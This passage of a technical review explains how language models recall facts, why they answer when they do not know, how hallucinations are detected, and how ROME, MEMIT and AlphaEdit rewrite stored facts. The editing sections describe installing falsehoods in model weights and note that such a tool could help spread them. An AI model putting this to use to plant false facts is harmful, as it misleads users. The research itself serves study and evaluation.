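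The contrast with left-to-right models is smaller when the relation comes before the name, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", because the vectors for her name can then include the relation in those models too. Hochman and colleagues compared the two word orders and found no strong trend, but few of their prompts put the name first.

### How much of recall these methods explain

Even the largest model in these studies, with 14 billion parameters, is much smaller than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. The prompts are also much simpler than most questions people ask. Hochman and colleagues used only single-token answers, and Geva and colleagues looked only at the first token of each answer, which for "Washington" might be "Wash". A map of one prediction covers only a small part of what a reasoning model does when it lists the kings of Nepal before naming the tenth, because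 the model retrieves many facts and uses its own earlier text as a prompt.

Some leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain everything inside a model. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to more directly useful problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. This has proven difficult, and the team now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have proven more tractable.

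Lindsey attributes the change partly to safety problems becoming more urgent, so it isn't simply an admission that the older approach failed. Research on individual components has also progressed. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire published an analysis of neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model that Meng and colleagues traced. The model has 307,200 neurons, each corresponding to one key and its value. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of them. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

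Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, quotes a preliminary estimate of roughly 90% for the newer Qwen3-32B, but warns against comparing it directly with the earlier 1.7%. Even if the estimates are right, recalling a fact can involve hundreds of active neurons per layer. Someone who knew what each neuron responded to would still have to work out how the neurons together produce "Seattle".

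The most serious limit for the study of factual errors is the choice of prompts. Geva and colleagues, Choe and colleagues, and Hochman and colleagues all kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, because they needed a right answer to see what would destroy or restore it. Their evidence therefore describes successful recall. It can't show what differs inside the model when a fact is missing, or when the model has stored a fact but can't produce it.

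On these accounts, recall could fail if the early MLPs don't recognize an obscure subject, or if an unusual wording prevents the relation from reaching the end of the prompt in a usable form. Researchers could test these possibilities by tracing the same fact through a wording that produces the right answer and one that doesn't. The additive account may also explain why wrong answers are so often plausible. If the model has stored nothing about a building, the relation heads could still raise the scores of countries, and the most common country might score highest.

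## Why a model answers when it does not know

A model that has no answer stored could write "I don't know" instead of guessing, but models differ widely in how often they do this. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested whether a panel of models recognized particular names. When a name was obscure, some models often replied "unknown", while others wrote a confident biography every time.

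Scoring rules that reward guessing may explain why developers end up with models that never decline to answer, but not what happens inside a model when it answers a question it should have declined. Researchers have found several internal signals that tend to appear when a model doesn't know the answer, but models often answer even when such a signal is present.

### Known and unknown names

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors by adding together a few directions from a list of thousands. Because only a few directions are active at once, each one often matches something people can recognize, such as a topic or a tone.

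Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for signs that a model recognizes a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Google's Gemma 2 models complete statements about them, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers dropped the names in between. They then examined the vector at the last token of each name and gave every direction $j$ a score:

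$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

Here $f_j$ is the share of names in each group that activate the direction. The best directions were in the middle layers, and some worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men". The researchers found another by reversing the subtraction, and it was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

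To test whether these directions affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened them while the chat version of the smaller model answered questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" direction raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for all four kinds of name. It even made the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. Strengthening the "known" direction lowered refusals only slightly, though in one case it led the model to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. When the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the network could write to the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply.

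The autoencoders had learned their directions from the base model, which had not been post-trained. Ferrando and colleagues therefore suggest that pretraining produces the recognition signal and that post-training connects it to refusal. This is plausible, since distinguishing famous names from unfamiliar ones already helps a model predict text during pretraining.

The signal also affects recall. In Gemma, as in the older models that Geva and colleagues studied, attention heads in the upper layers extract facts from the vector at the end of a name. These heads paid less attention to unknown names than to known ones. Strengthening the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to famous names.

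However, the interventions were crude, because the researchers added a vector about twice as long as the one already there, which is far outside anything the model would normally compute. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The results show that the direction can cause a refusal, but they provide less evidence about how much it contributes to ordinary refusals.

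Ferrando and colleagues also looked at questions that a small Gemma chat model had attempted, and searched for a direction that separated right answers from wrong ones. The best one had an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In ordinary text, this direction was most active on phrases about missing information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The model answered the questions even though it had some internal indication that it might be wrong.

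### When a familiar name switches off refusal

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in terms of features, which are much like the directions a sparse autoencoder finds. In a chat, the features that lead the model to reply that it has too little information are active by default. A question about Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress these default features, and the model answers. Nothing suppresses them when the question is about Michael Batkin, whom the model doesn't recognize, so it declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

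The model refuses by default only in the chat format. Given just the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball", because a document that begins this way usually goes on to name a sport.

The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but can't correctly answer the question about it. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any suppression, when asked for a paper by a less famous researcher.

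This helps explain why models invent references, which the singleton rate did not explain well. A scientist's name can be familiar from thousands of pages that never list the scientist's papers. The same failure could occur with a fact the model has stored but can't recall, since a familiar name doesn't guarantee retrieval.

Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, whereas a similar intervention had stopped Gemma from answering about LeBron James. The models and methods differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but the details of the mechanism vary.

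Patterns in the training data can also make a model more likely to answer when it does not know. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of a spurious correlation in the data and found that models were much less likely to say "I don't know" about unknown people when the correlation was strong. Similarly, a model may guess a birthplace from an Italian-sounding name like Giuseppe Rossi and treat the guess as a remembered fact.

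Some models do not decline by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, 784 questions. Some were about obscure facts that its training data probably contained, such as who won the Oscar for best actor in 1968. The model got about two thirds of these wrong and never declined. All 147 of its refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. The date, rather than the lack of knowledge, seems to have triggered the refusals.

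Kazei also looked for a distinct internal sign of making things up and found none. In this model, inventing an answer looked like ordinary answering with the fact missing. Qwen3-1.7B seems to answer by default, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku declines unless something overrides that default. The most likely explanation is a difference in post-training, but nobody has tested this by training the same model in both ways.

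### A margin between answering and abstaining

Recognizing a name is only one influence on whether a model answers. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the outcome of all such influences just before the model writes its first word. They listed the tokens with which models begin an abstention, such as the start of "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence". Call this set $\mathcal{A}$ and the rest of the vocabulary $\mathcal{C}$. If $z_t(x)$ is the score, or logit, that the model gives token $t$ after reading question $x$, the commit-abstain margin is

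$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t\in\mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t\in\mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

If the best answering token scores 14 and the best abstaining token scores 11, the margin is 3. A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and a negative margin predicts that it will abstain. These predictions matched what the models wrote 97.6% of the time.

The researchers tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with a mean AUROC of 0.811, so the models did respond differently to them. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

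The margin also favored abstention on 32% of the answerable questions. The models therefore did not simply answer too often, and making them more likely to abstain on all questions would have lost many correct answers.

To find the components of the network responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and MLP sublayer. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the tuning twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close them all. Most gates moved as pushed. The components whose gates did not made up the "circuit", which contained a median of 5.2% of all components.

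Nguyen and colleagues divide the circuit into parts that promote answering, which tend to be in earlier layers, and parts that promote abstention. The margin in favor of answering rises through most of the network whether or not the model finally abstains. When the model does abstain, the margin falls sharply only in about the last fifth of the network. On this account, a model answers when it shouldn't because the correction comes late and is too weak.

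The evidence for the division is mixed. Moderately amplifying the parts labelled as promoting answers raised the share of unanswerable questions that models answered from 29.6% to 41.8%, and amplifying the parts labelled as promoting abstention lowered it to 19.7%. Both results fit the labels. But removing the parts labelled as promoting answers should have made the models abstain more, and it mostly made them answer more. It flipped 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these parts also help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. If so, "promoting answers" is an incomplete description of what they do.

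The evidence that the circuit contains useful information is stronger. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict, from the contributions of the circuit's components, whether the model should answer. The classifier was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of the margin, and it cut needless abstentions from 32% to 12.7%. A classifier trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit did no better than the margin, so the gain didn't come just from having labelled examples. The gain was 6.9 points on two datasets not used in training.

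The practical advantage over other methods is smaller. HaMI, an earlier detector that reads the model's full internal vectors, averaged about 79% on the same test. The circuit mainly adds evidence that the final margin loses information the individual components still carry.

### Unanswerable is not the same as unknown

The questions in these datasets are unanswerable for anyone. KUQ contains questions that have no definitive answer. SQuAD 2.0 has questions about passages that don't contain the answer, and MuSiQue has questions that take several steps to answer, with one of the necessary documents removed. None of these datasets tests the ordinary case of a fact that is on record but missing from a particular model. For example, the number of games Matija Radović played for Hofstra can be looked up, but most models should still decline to give it.

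A model might be able to recognize questions that nobody can answer without being able to detect gaps in its own knowledge. For example, it might learn from the wording alone that nobody can know who will win an election in 2060, but still be unable to identify which basketball statistics it has stored. Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions from their claims, so their results don't show how well a model can detect these gaps.

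Kazei's study addresses this more directly, because it tests whether an internal signal contains information beyond the question's wording. Kazei trained probes on the model's internal vector just before its first word and compared them with classifiers given only features of the question, such as its words, length and topic. In predicting whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly, the probe outperformed the best of these classifiers by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. The probe added little when predicting whether Qwen's answer would be right, with a gain of at most about 3 points, which is within the noise.

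Llama 3.2 3B did much better on this measure, with its probe beating the text-only classifiers by 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of trivia questions. Kazei notes that the developers of Llama 3 trained it to decline questions that it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and found no similar step in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. That training may explain the difference, though three small models are too few to establish this. If it does, developers can strengthen a model's internal signal that it lacks an answer.

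Kazei then tried to turn wrong answers into refusals by pushing Qwen's internal vector towards refusal. The push could make every reply open like a refusal, often with the word "As", but only about a third became complete refusals. The rest went back to answering the question. Forcing the opening word alone worked just as well. Pushing the vector the other way turned most refusals into invented answers but left correct answers intact. The refusal direction controls how a reply begins, not what the model knows. A margin computed from the first word predicts normal behaviour well, but it may therefore be a poor guide once somebody has interfered with the model.

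### Neurons that predict hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that less than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether it is hallucinating. They collected right and wrong answers to trivia questions and measured how much each MLP neuron contributed while the model wrote the answer. They then trained a classifier on these measurements, with a penalty that reduces most neurons' weights to zero. The H-Neurons are the few that still counted towards a prediction of hallucination.

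In Gemma 3 27B, this classifier judged 83.6% of trivia answers correctly, compared with 65.2% for one that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. It scored 95.9% on questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap". But the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.1% on the same invented subjects, which is worse than chance.

When Gao and colleagues amplified the H-Neurons, models became more likely to accept false premises, to give up a right answer after a user objected and to follow harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply, and that inventing an answer is one way of giving users what they ask for. The neurons also predicted hallucinations in the models before post-training, so the researchers trace the neurons to pretraining.

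Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on two models with four billion parameters each, and the prediction held up. On trivia questions, a classifier using nine of Gemma 3 4B's 348,160 neurons had an AUROC of 0.811. On biomedical questions, eight neurons were enough for an AUROC of 0.974, but on a third set of questions the score was only 0.628.

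The selected neurons were much less special than the original claim suggests. Across the three question sets, 19 of the 22 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the method had left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one more or less arbitrarily. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave sets of neurons that only partly overlapped, and no neuron was selected for all three question sets. A small group of neurons can therefore predict hallucination because the signal is spread across many neurons.

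Cavus and colleagues also switched the selected neurons off. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when they switched off random neurons in the same layers. In the other model, which specializes in medicine, accuracy on biomedical questions fell by 0.9 points. They interpret these small but statistically significant changes as evidence that the neurons influence behaviour.

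Switching off the neurons made answers less accurate, which is unexpected if they cause hallucinations. One possible reason is that the researchers counted refusals as wrong. If the models declined to answer more often, their accuracy could fall even as they made up fewer answers, which would fit the idea that the neurons contribute to a tendency to comply. But the neurons may also do something useful. The study didn't report refusals separately or test for general damage, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

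### Comparing repeated answers

A developer can also look for guessing without examining the model's internals, by checking whether repeated answers agree, as Kalai and colleagues did with two answers. This is difficult because correct answers vary too, at least in wording. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by comparing meanings. Their program collects ten answers and uses a language model to group them, putting two answers together if each implies the other. It then calculates

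$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,\ln P(c\mid x)$$

where $P(c\mid x)$ is the probability that an answer to question $x$ has meaning $c$. In the simplest version, this is just the share of the ten answers in each group. If all ten agree, the semantic entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30.

A Llama 2 model gave a different account each time it was asked about the function of a protein called STARD10. One answer involved cell movement and another the breakdown of fats. Semantic entropy correctly marked these answers as guesses. The model always answered Portugal when asked which country has fado as its national music. Semantic entropy can also be too strict. It treated answers that dated the launch of a television service to 1998 as disagreeing with answers that gave 1 October 1998.

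Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated from the wording alone scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698. The simplest version doesn't need access to the model's weights, so it works on commercial models, but a developer has to pay for ten answers to each question.

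For longer texts, the program breaks the answer into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and has the model answer those questions again. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people. This method detected false claims better than asking the model directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

Semantic entropy did badly in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, with an average AUROC of about 0.53. This is probably because the method detects variation between answers, and a model can respond to an unanswerable question with ten matching inventions or ten matching refusals. Both have low entropy, so the method is good at detecting guessing only when the model doesn't tend to repeat the same guess.

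### Errors that never vary

Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't catch errors a model makes consistently. For example, if a model has learned a popular myth as fact, its answers can have a semantic entropy of zero.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how serious this gap is. It called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning, and tested how well several methods could tell such errors from correct answers. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

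| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's wording | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's internal vectors | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy was almost bound to fail on these errors, because Tan and colleagues selected them for their lack of variation. The fall in the other scores is more informative. The probe doesn't depend on repeated answers, yet it was also worse at detecting self-consistent errors. When a model always gives the same wrong answer, its internal state looks more like it does when the answer is right.

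Self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer, may also matter more as models improve. Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between attempts but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their total. These models all date from 2024, and nobody has repeated the count on today's much larger ones.

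Adding a second model helped because different models tend to make different consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. This suggests that most of these errors are not widespread myths, which both models would probably have learned from the web, although the larger Llama model may have known more. Tan and colleagues don't know what causes the errors. A checker built on another model can warn a user about such an error, but the original model will keep making it until someone changes its weights.

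## How knowledge editing rewrites a stored fact

Fine-tuning a model on the right answer can change a fact stored in its weights, but it can also damage other facts. Knowledge editing is meant to change one chosen fact, or a long list of them, without retraining the model or altering its other answers. The best-known editing methods rewrite MLP sublayers, because causal tracing suggested that these supply information about a subject at the last token of its name.

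### What an edit has to achieve

An edit replaces the object in a triple (s, r, o) to give (s, r, o*). For example, it might change (Space Needle, located in, Seattle) to (Space Needle, located in, Paris). *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) defines three measures of success, where $f$ is the model before the edit and $f^*$ is the model after it.

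| Measure | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | $f^*(q)=o^*$ for the edited statement $q$ | "The Space Needle is located in the city of" now produces "Paris" |
| Generality | $f^*(q')=o^*$ for a rewording $q'$ | "Where would I find the Space Needle?" also produces "Paris" |
| Locality | $f^*(u)=f(u)$ for an unrelated question $u$ | Pike Place Market, another Seattle landmark, stays in Seattle |

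Other papers call these efficacy, generalization and specificity. No single measure is enough, because an editor that does nothing has perfect locality, and a model that gives the new answer to every question has perfect reliability and generality. Many papers therefore report the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any of them is low. Locality here compares the model's answers only with its answers before the edit, so a model that keeps giving an old wrong answer still passes.

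Researchers often check fluency too. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) would count it as a failure if a model edited to say that Michael Jordan plays baseball could then only repeat the word "baseball".

### Deriving the ROME update

Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in the paper that used causal tracing on GPT-2 XL. ROME changes only the second weight matrix, $W$, of a single MLP. This matrix multiplies a vector $k$, the activity of all the layer's neurons at one token, to produce the MLP's output, $v = Wk$. The researchers call $k$ the key and $v$ the value. Here, a key is the joint activity of thousands of neurons and represents a subject, and a value represents what the model has stored about that subject. In the lookup-table picture of the MLP, by contrast, each neuron had its own key and value.

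Put all the stored keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and their values as the columns of $V$. The derivation assumes that training has already found the $W$ with the smallest squared error $\|WK-V\|^2$. At that minimum,

$$WKK^T = VK^T$$

The edited matrix $W'$ should keep the same error as small as possible while returning exactly the new value for the edited subject, so that $W'k=v$. Minimizing under this constraint, with a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$, gives

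$$W'KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k^T$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^T$, leaves $(W'-W)C=\Lambda k^T$. Since $C$ is symmetric, this means

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^T$$

Substituting this into $W'k=v$ then determines $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v-Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^T k}$$

The numerator is the difference between the desired output and the matrix's current output. Nobody has a list of a model's stored keys, so the researchers estimate $C$ from the keys that arise when the model processes a sample of Wikipedia text.

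For any other key $x$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k)^Tx$. The edit therefore has an unintended effect on $x$ unless that number is zero.

### A worked example

Let the keys have only two dimensions, and let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself. Suppose the stored keys are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Then

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

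We want the key $k=(1,0)$ to return $v=(0,1)$. The first column of $C^{-1}$ gives $C^{-1}k=(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13)$, and its product with $k$ is $\tfrac23$. The gap $v-Wk$ is $(-1,1)$, so $\Lambda=(-1.5,\,1.5)$ and

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1&0.5\\1&-0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The edited key now returns $(0,1)$, as required. The key $(1,2)$ still returns $(1,2)$, because $\tfrac23\times1-\tfrac13\times2=0$. But the edit also had an unintended effect: the key $(0,1)$ now returns $(0.5,\,0.5)$ instead of $(0,1)$.

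Some damage was unavoidable because matrix multiplication is linear, so the output for $(1,1)$ must be the sum of the outputs for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Changing the output for $(1,0)$ while leaving the output for $(0,1)$ alone shifts the output for $(1,1)$ by the full amount of the edit, from $(1,1)$ to $(0,2)$. ROME instead shifts the outputs for $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ by half as much each, which reduces their total squared error from 2 to 1.

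A real model has far more room, but still a limited amount. A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 dimensions, one for each neuron in the layer, so the keys for the more than 20,000 subjects in the test set described below can't all be linearly independent.

### Choosing the key and the value

To find the key for the Space Needle, Meng and colleagues run the model on 50 short random texts that each end in the building's name. They record the neurons' activity at the last token of the name, in the layer they want to edit. They then average it across the texts, because the activity depends partly on what comes before the name.

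The value takes more work, since nobody knows in advance which vector means "located in Paris". The researchers find one by gradient descent, adjusting a trial vector $z$ until it has the right effect when they substitute it for the MLP's output at "Needle":

$$v=\arg\min_z\;\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N-\log P_z(o^*\mid x_j+p)\;+\;D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot\mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid p')\big)$$

The first term rewards a high probability of "Paris" after the prompt $p$, averaged over random openings $x_j$. In the second term, $p'$ is the prompt "Space Needle is a", and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions for it move from the original ones. This term discourages a vector that makes "Paris" likely by making the model describe the Space Needle as something else, such as a French restaurant. The search changes no weights. ROME writes the pair $(k,v)$ into the matrix only after the search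 has finished.

The key identifies only the Space Needle, so the new value replaces what this MLP contributes to every question about the building, including questions about its height and architect. The second term protects those answers only indirectly.

The researchers also tried the edit at other tokens and layers. It worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where they had measured the strongest effects with causal tracing. Generality peaked at layer 18.

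### The first tests

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on 10,000 records from zsRE, a set of factual questions. Each record had a statement to edit, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated fact. GPT-2 XL got 22.2% of the statements right before editing and 99.8% after ROME. Plain fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%. A constrained version of fine-tuning, which limits how much each weight can change, reached 92.3% on the statements but only 47.2% on the paraphrases, so in about half of the cases the model had learned little more than the wording of the statement.

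Two editors trained on zsRE data did better than ROME on this test, getting 90.0% and 99.3% of the paraphrases right. Locality scores were 23–25% for all methods, compared with 24.2% for the unedited model, because the unrelated facts were too far removed from the edited ones to reveal any damage. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris is much more likely to damage facts about other buildings in Seattle than facts picked at random.

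### Why the test edits are false

The researchers therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 edits that install falsehoods. One record changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edits use falsehoods because a model may already give a true fact a fairly high probability, and an editing method could then get credit for raising it only slightly. A false object starts out much less probable than the true one, so if the model rates it more probable afterwards, the edit must have caused the change.

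False edits also test locality more sharply. For each record, CounterFact includes prompts about similar subjects that share the original object, such as other physicists for Curie. The table gives results for 7,500 records on GPT-2 XL, one edit at a time. MEND is a neural network that other researchers trained to make edits.

| Editor | Prefers new object, edited statement | Prefers new object, paraphrases | Prefers true object, similar subjects |
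|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME is the only method here that does well in all three columns. In the Curie example, text from the model edited with ROME credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine but still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy. After the MEND edit, the text placed Millikan in medicine too. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. They more often judged ROME's texts consistent with the new fact, but found them somewhat less fluent.

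The scoring is lenient because the new object only has to be more probable than the true one, even if the model gives a third answer a higher probability than either. A model that ranked the two objects at random would score about 50% in every column.

CounterFact also tests editors on inserting false statements, while people want editors to correct errors. A true correction usually fits with the rest of the model's training data, while a falsehood contradicts it, so results on false edits may understate how well corrections would work. Meng and colleagues also acknowledge that a tool that reliably installs falsehoods could help someone spread them.

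### Thousands of edits at once

ROME handles one fact at a time. When the researchers applied it repeatedly to GPT-J, it worked well for about ten edits and was already getting worse at 32. Their next method, MEMIT, computes one change for a whole batch. It drops the demand that every new association be exact and minimizes the total squared error over old and new associations together. If $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new keys and values, the change to the matrix is

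$$\Delta = (V_1-WK_1)\,K_1^T\,(C_0+K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

Here $C_0$ is the average of $kk^T$ over a sample of ordinary keys, multiplied by a weight that sets how much the old associations count. A typical weight is 15,000. A larger weight preserves old facts better but stores the new ones less exactly.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, since smaller changes to each matrix tend to do less harm. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first finds a target vector for the subject's last token after layer 8 that makes the model give the new answer. At layer 3 it writes one sixth of the difference between the current vector and the target, then runs the model again, because a change in one layer alters the keys in all later ones. It writes a fifth of the remaining difference at layer 4, a quarter at layer 5, and so on up to layer 8, where it writes all that remains.

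After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits, GPT-J ranked the new object above the true one for 98.9% of the edited statements and 88.6% of the paraphrases. It ranked the true object higher for 73.7% of the similar subjects, down from 83.5% before editing. Making the same edits one at a time with ROME scored 50% on all three measures, the same as ranking the objects at random. Fine-tuning scored 99.4% on the edited statements, but the model could no longer write normal text. MEMIT took over seven hours, mostly because the program searched for the target vectors one after another.

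Meng and colleagues also used MEMIT to add 10,000 true facts from zsRE, and the model then got 96.7% of the statements and 89.7% of the paraphrases right. These scores require the right answer to be the model's top prediction, so they don't show whether true facts are easier to install than false ones. Some kinds of fact were harder to change than others, and every editing method had trouble with the sport an athlete plays.

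Triples with one right object suit encyclopedic facts better than common sense, which can allow several right answers. An apple, for example, can be red or green but not transparent. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) adapted MEMIT to statements that a model must judge plausible or implausible, such as "Soil absorbs oil". Editing at the subject alone worked poorly, so they also tried editing at the verb and the object. The adapted method beat fine-tuning by about 11 F1 points on two sets of such statements, but the researchers first had to fine-tune GPT-2 to make these judgments at all.

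### Sparing the directions that stored facts use

MEMIT balances new facts against old ones, and over many rounds of editing the small losses add up. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed removing the tradeoff by allowing only changes that have no effect on stored keys. If $K_0$ holds the keys to protect, the change $\Delta$ must satisfy $\Delta K_0=0$, because then

$$(W+\Delta)K_0 = WK_0$$

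To find such changes, AlphaEdit takes the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts and calculates the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^T$. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the stored keys along its eigenvector, so it is zero when no stored key has a component in that direction. AlphaEdit uses the eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$ and forms the projection $P=\hat U\hat U^T$. Multiplying a proposed change by $P$ removes the part that would act on stored keys. AlphaEdit then fits the new facts using only the part that remains, with a penalty for disturbing earlier edits.

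The two-dimensional example has no such directions, because the eigenvalues of $C$ there are 1 and 3. AlphaEdit therefore couldn't make the edit. The method depends on a large model having many directions that its stored facts hardly use, and on the new key lying partly in them. Even in a large model, the eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. Fang and colleagues treat anything up to 0.01 as zero, so the method protects existing facts only approximately. It also protects only facts whose keys resemble those in the sample.

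After 2,000 CounterFact edits to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, in batches of 100, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on the edited statements and 94.2% on paraphrases, while MEMIT scored about 65% on each. The model's score on similar subjects fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. The drop with AlphaEdit is hard to reconcile with a proof that stored knowledge stays unchanged, unless most of those subjects fell outside what the projection protects.

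Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got almost the same scores on the original models. AlphaEdit also worked on Qwen2.5-3B, but on Gemma 2 2B it reached only 45% on the edited statements. Gemma rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this breaks the method's assumption that a change to the matrix carries through unchanged. They also report a failure on Phi-3, but their unedited Phi-3 already scored close to chance, so that result may reflect a problem with their test.

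Direct changes to the weights are still an active line of work. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, point out that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all come from one formula with two weights, one for new facts and one for old:

$$\lambda_1\|(W+\Delta)K_1-V_1\|^2+\lambda_2\|(W+\Delta)K_0-V_0\|^2$$

Letting $\lambda_1$ grow without limit forces the new facts to be exact, as in ROME. Letting $\lambda_2$ grow without limit gives AlphaEdit, and MEMIT lies in between. If the update carries forward a running sum of past keys, editing facts one by one in a layer gives the same matrix as editing them all together. With 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B, the model ranked the new CounterFact answer first for 91.3% of the edited statements but only 49.0% of the paraphrases.

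### Networks that learn to edit

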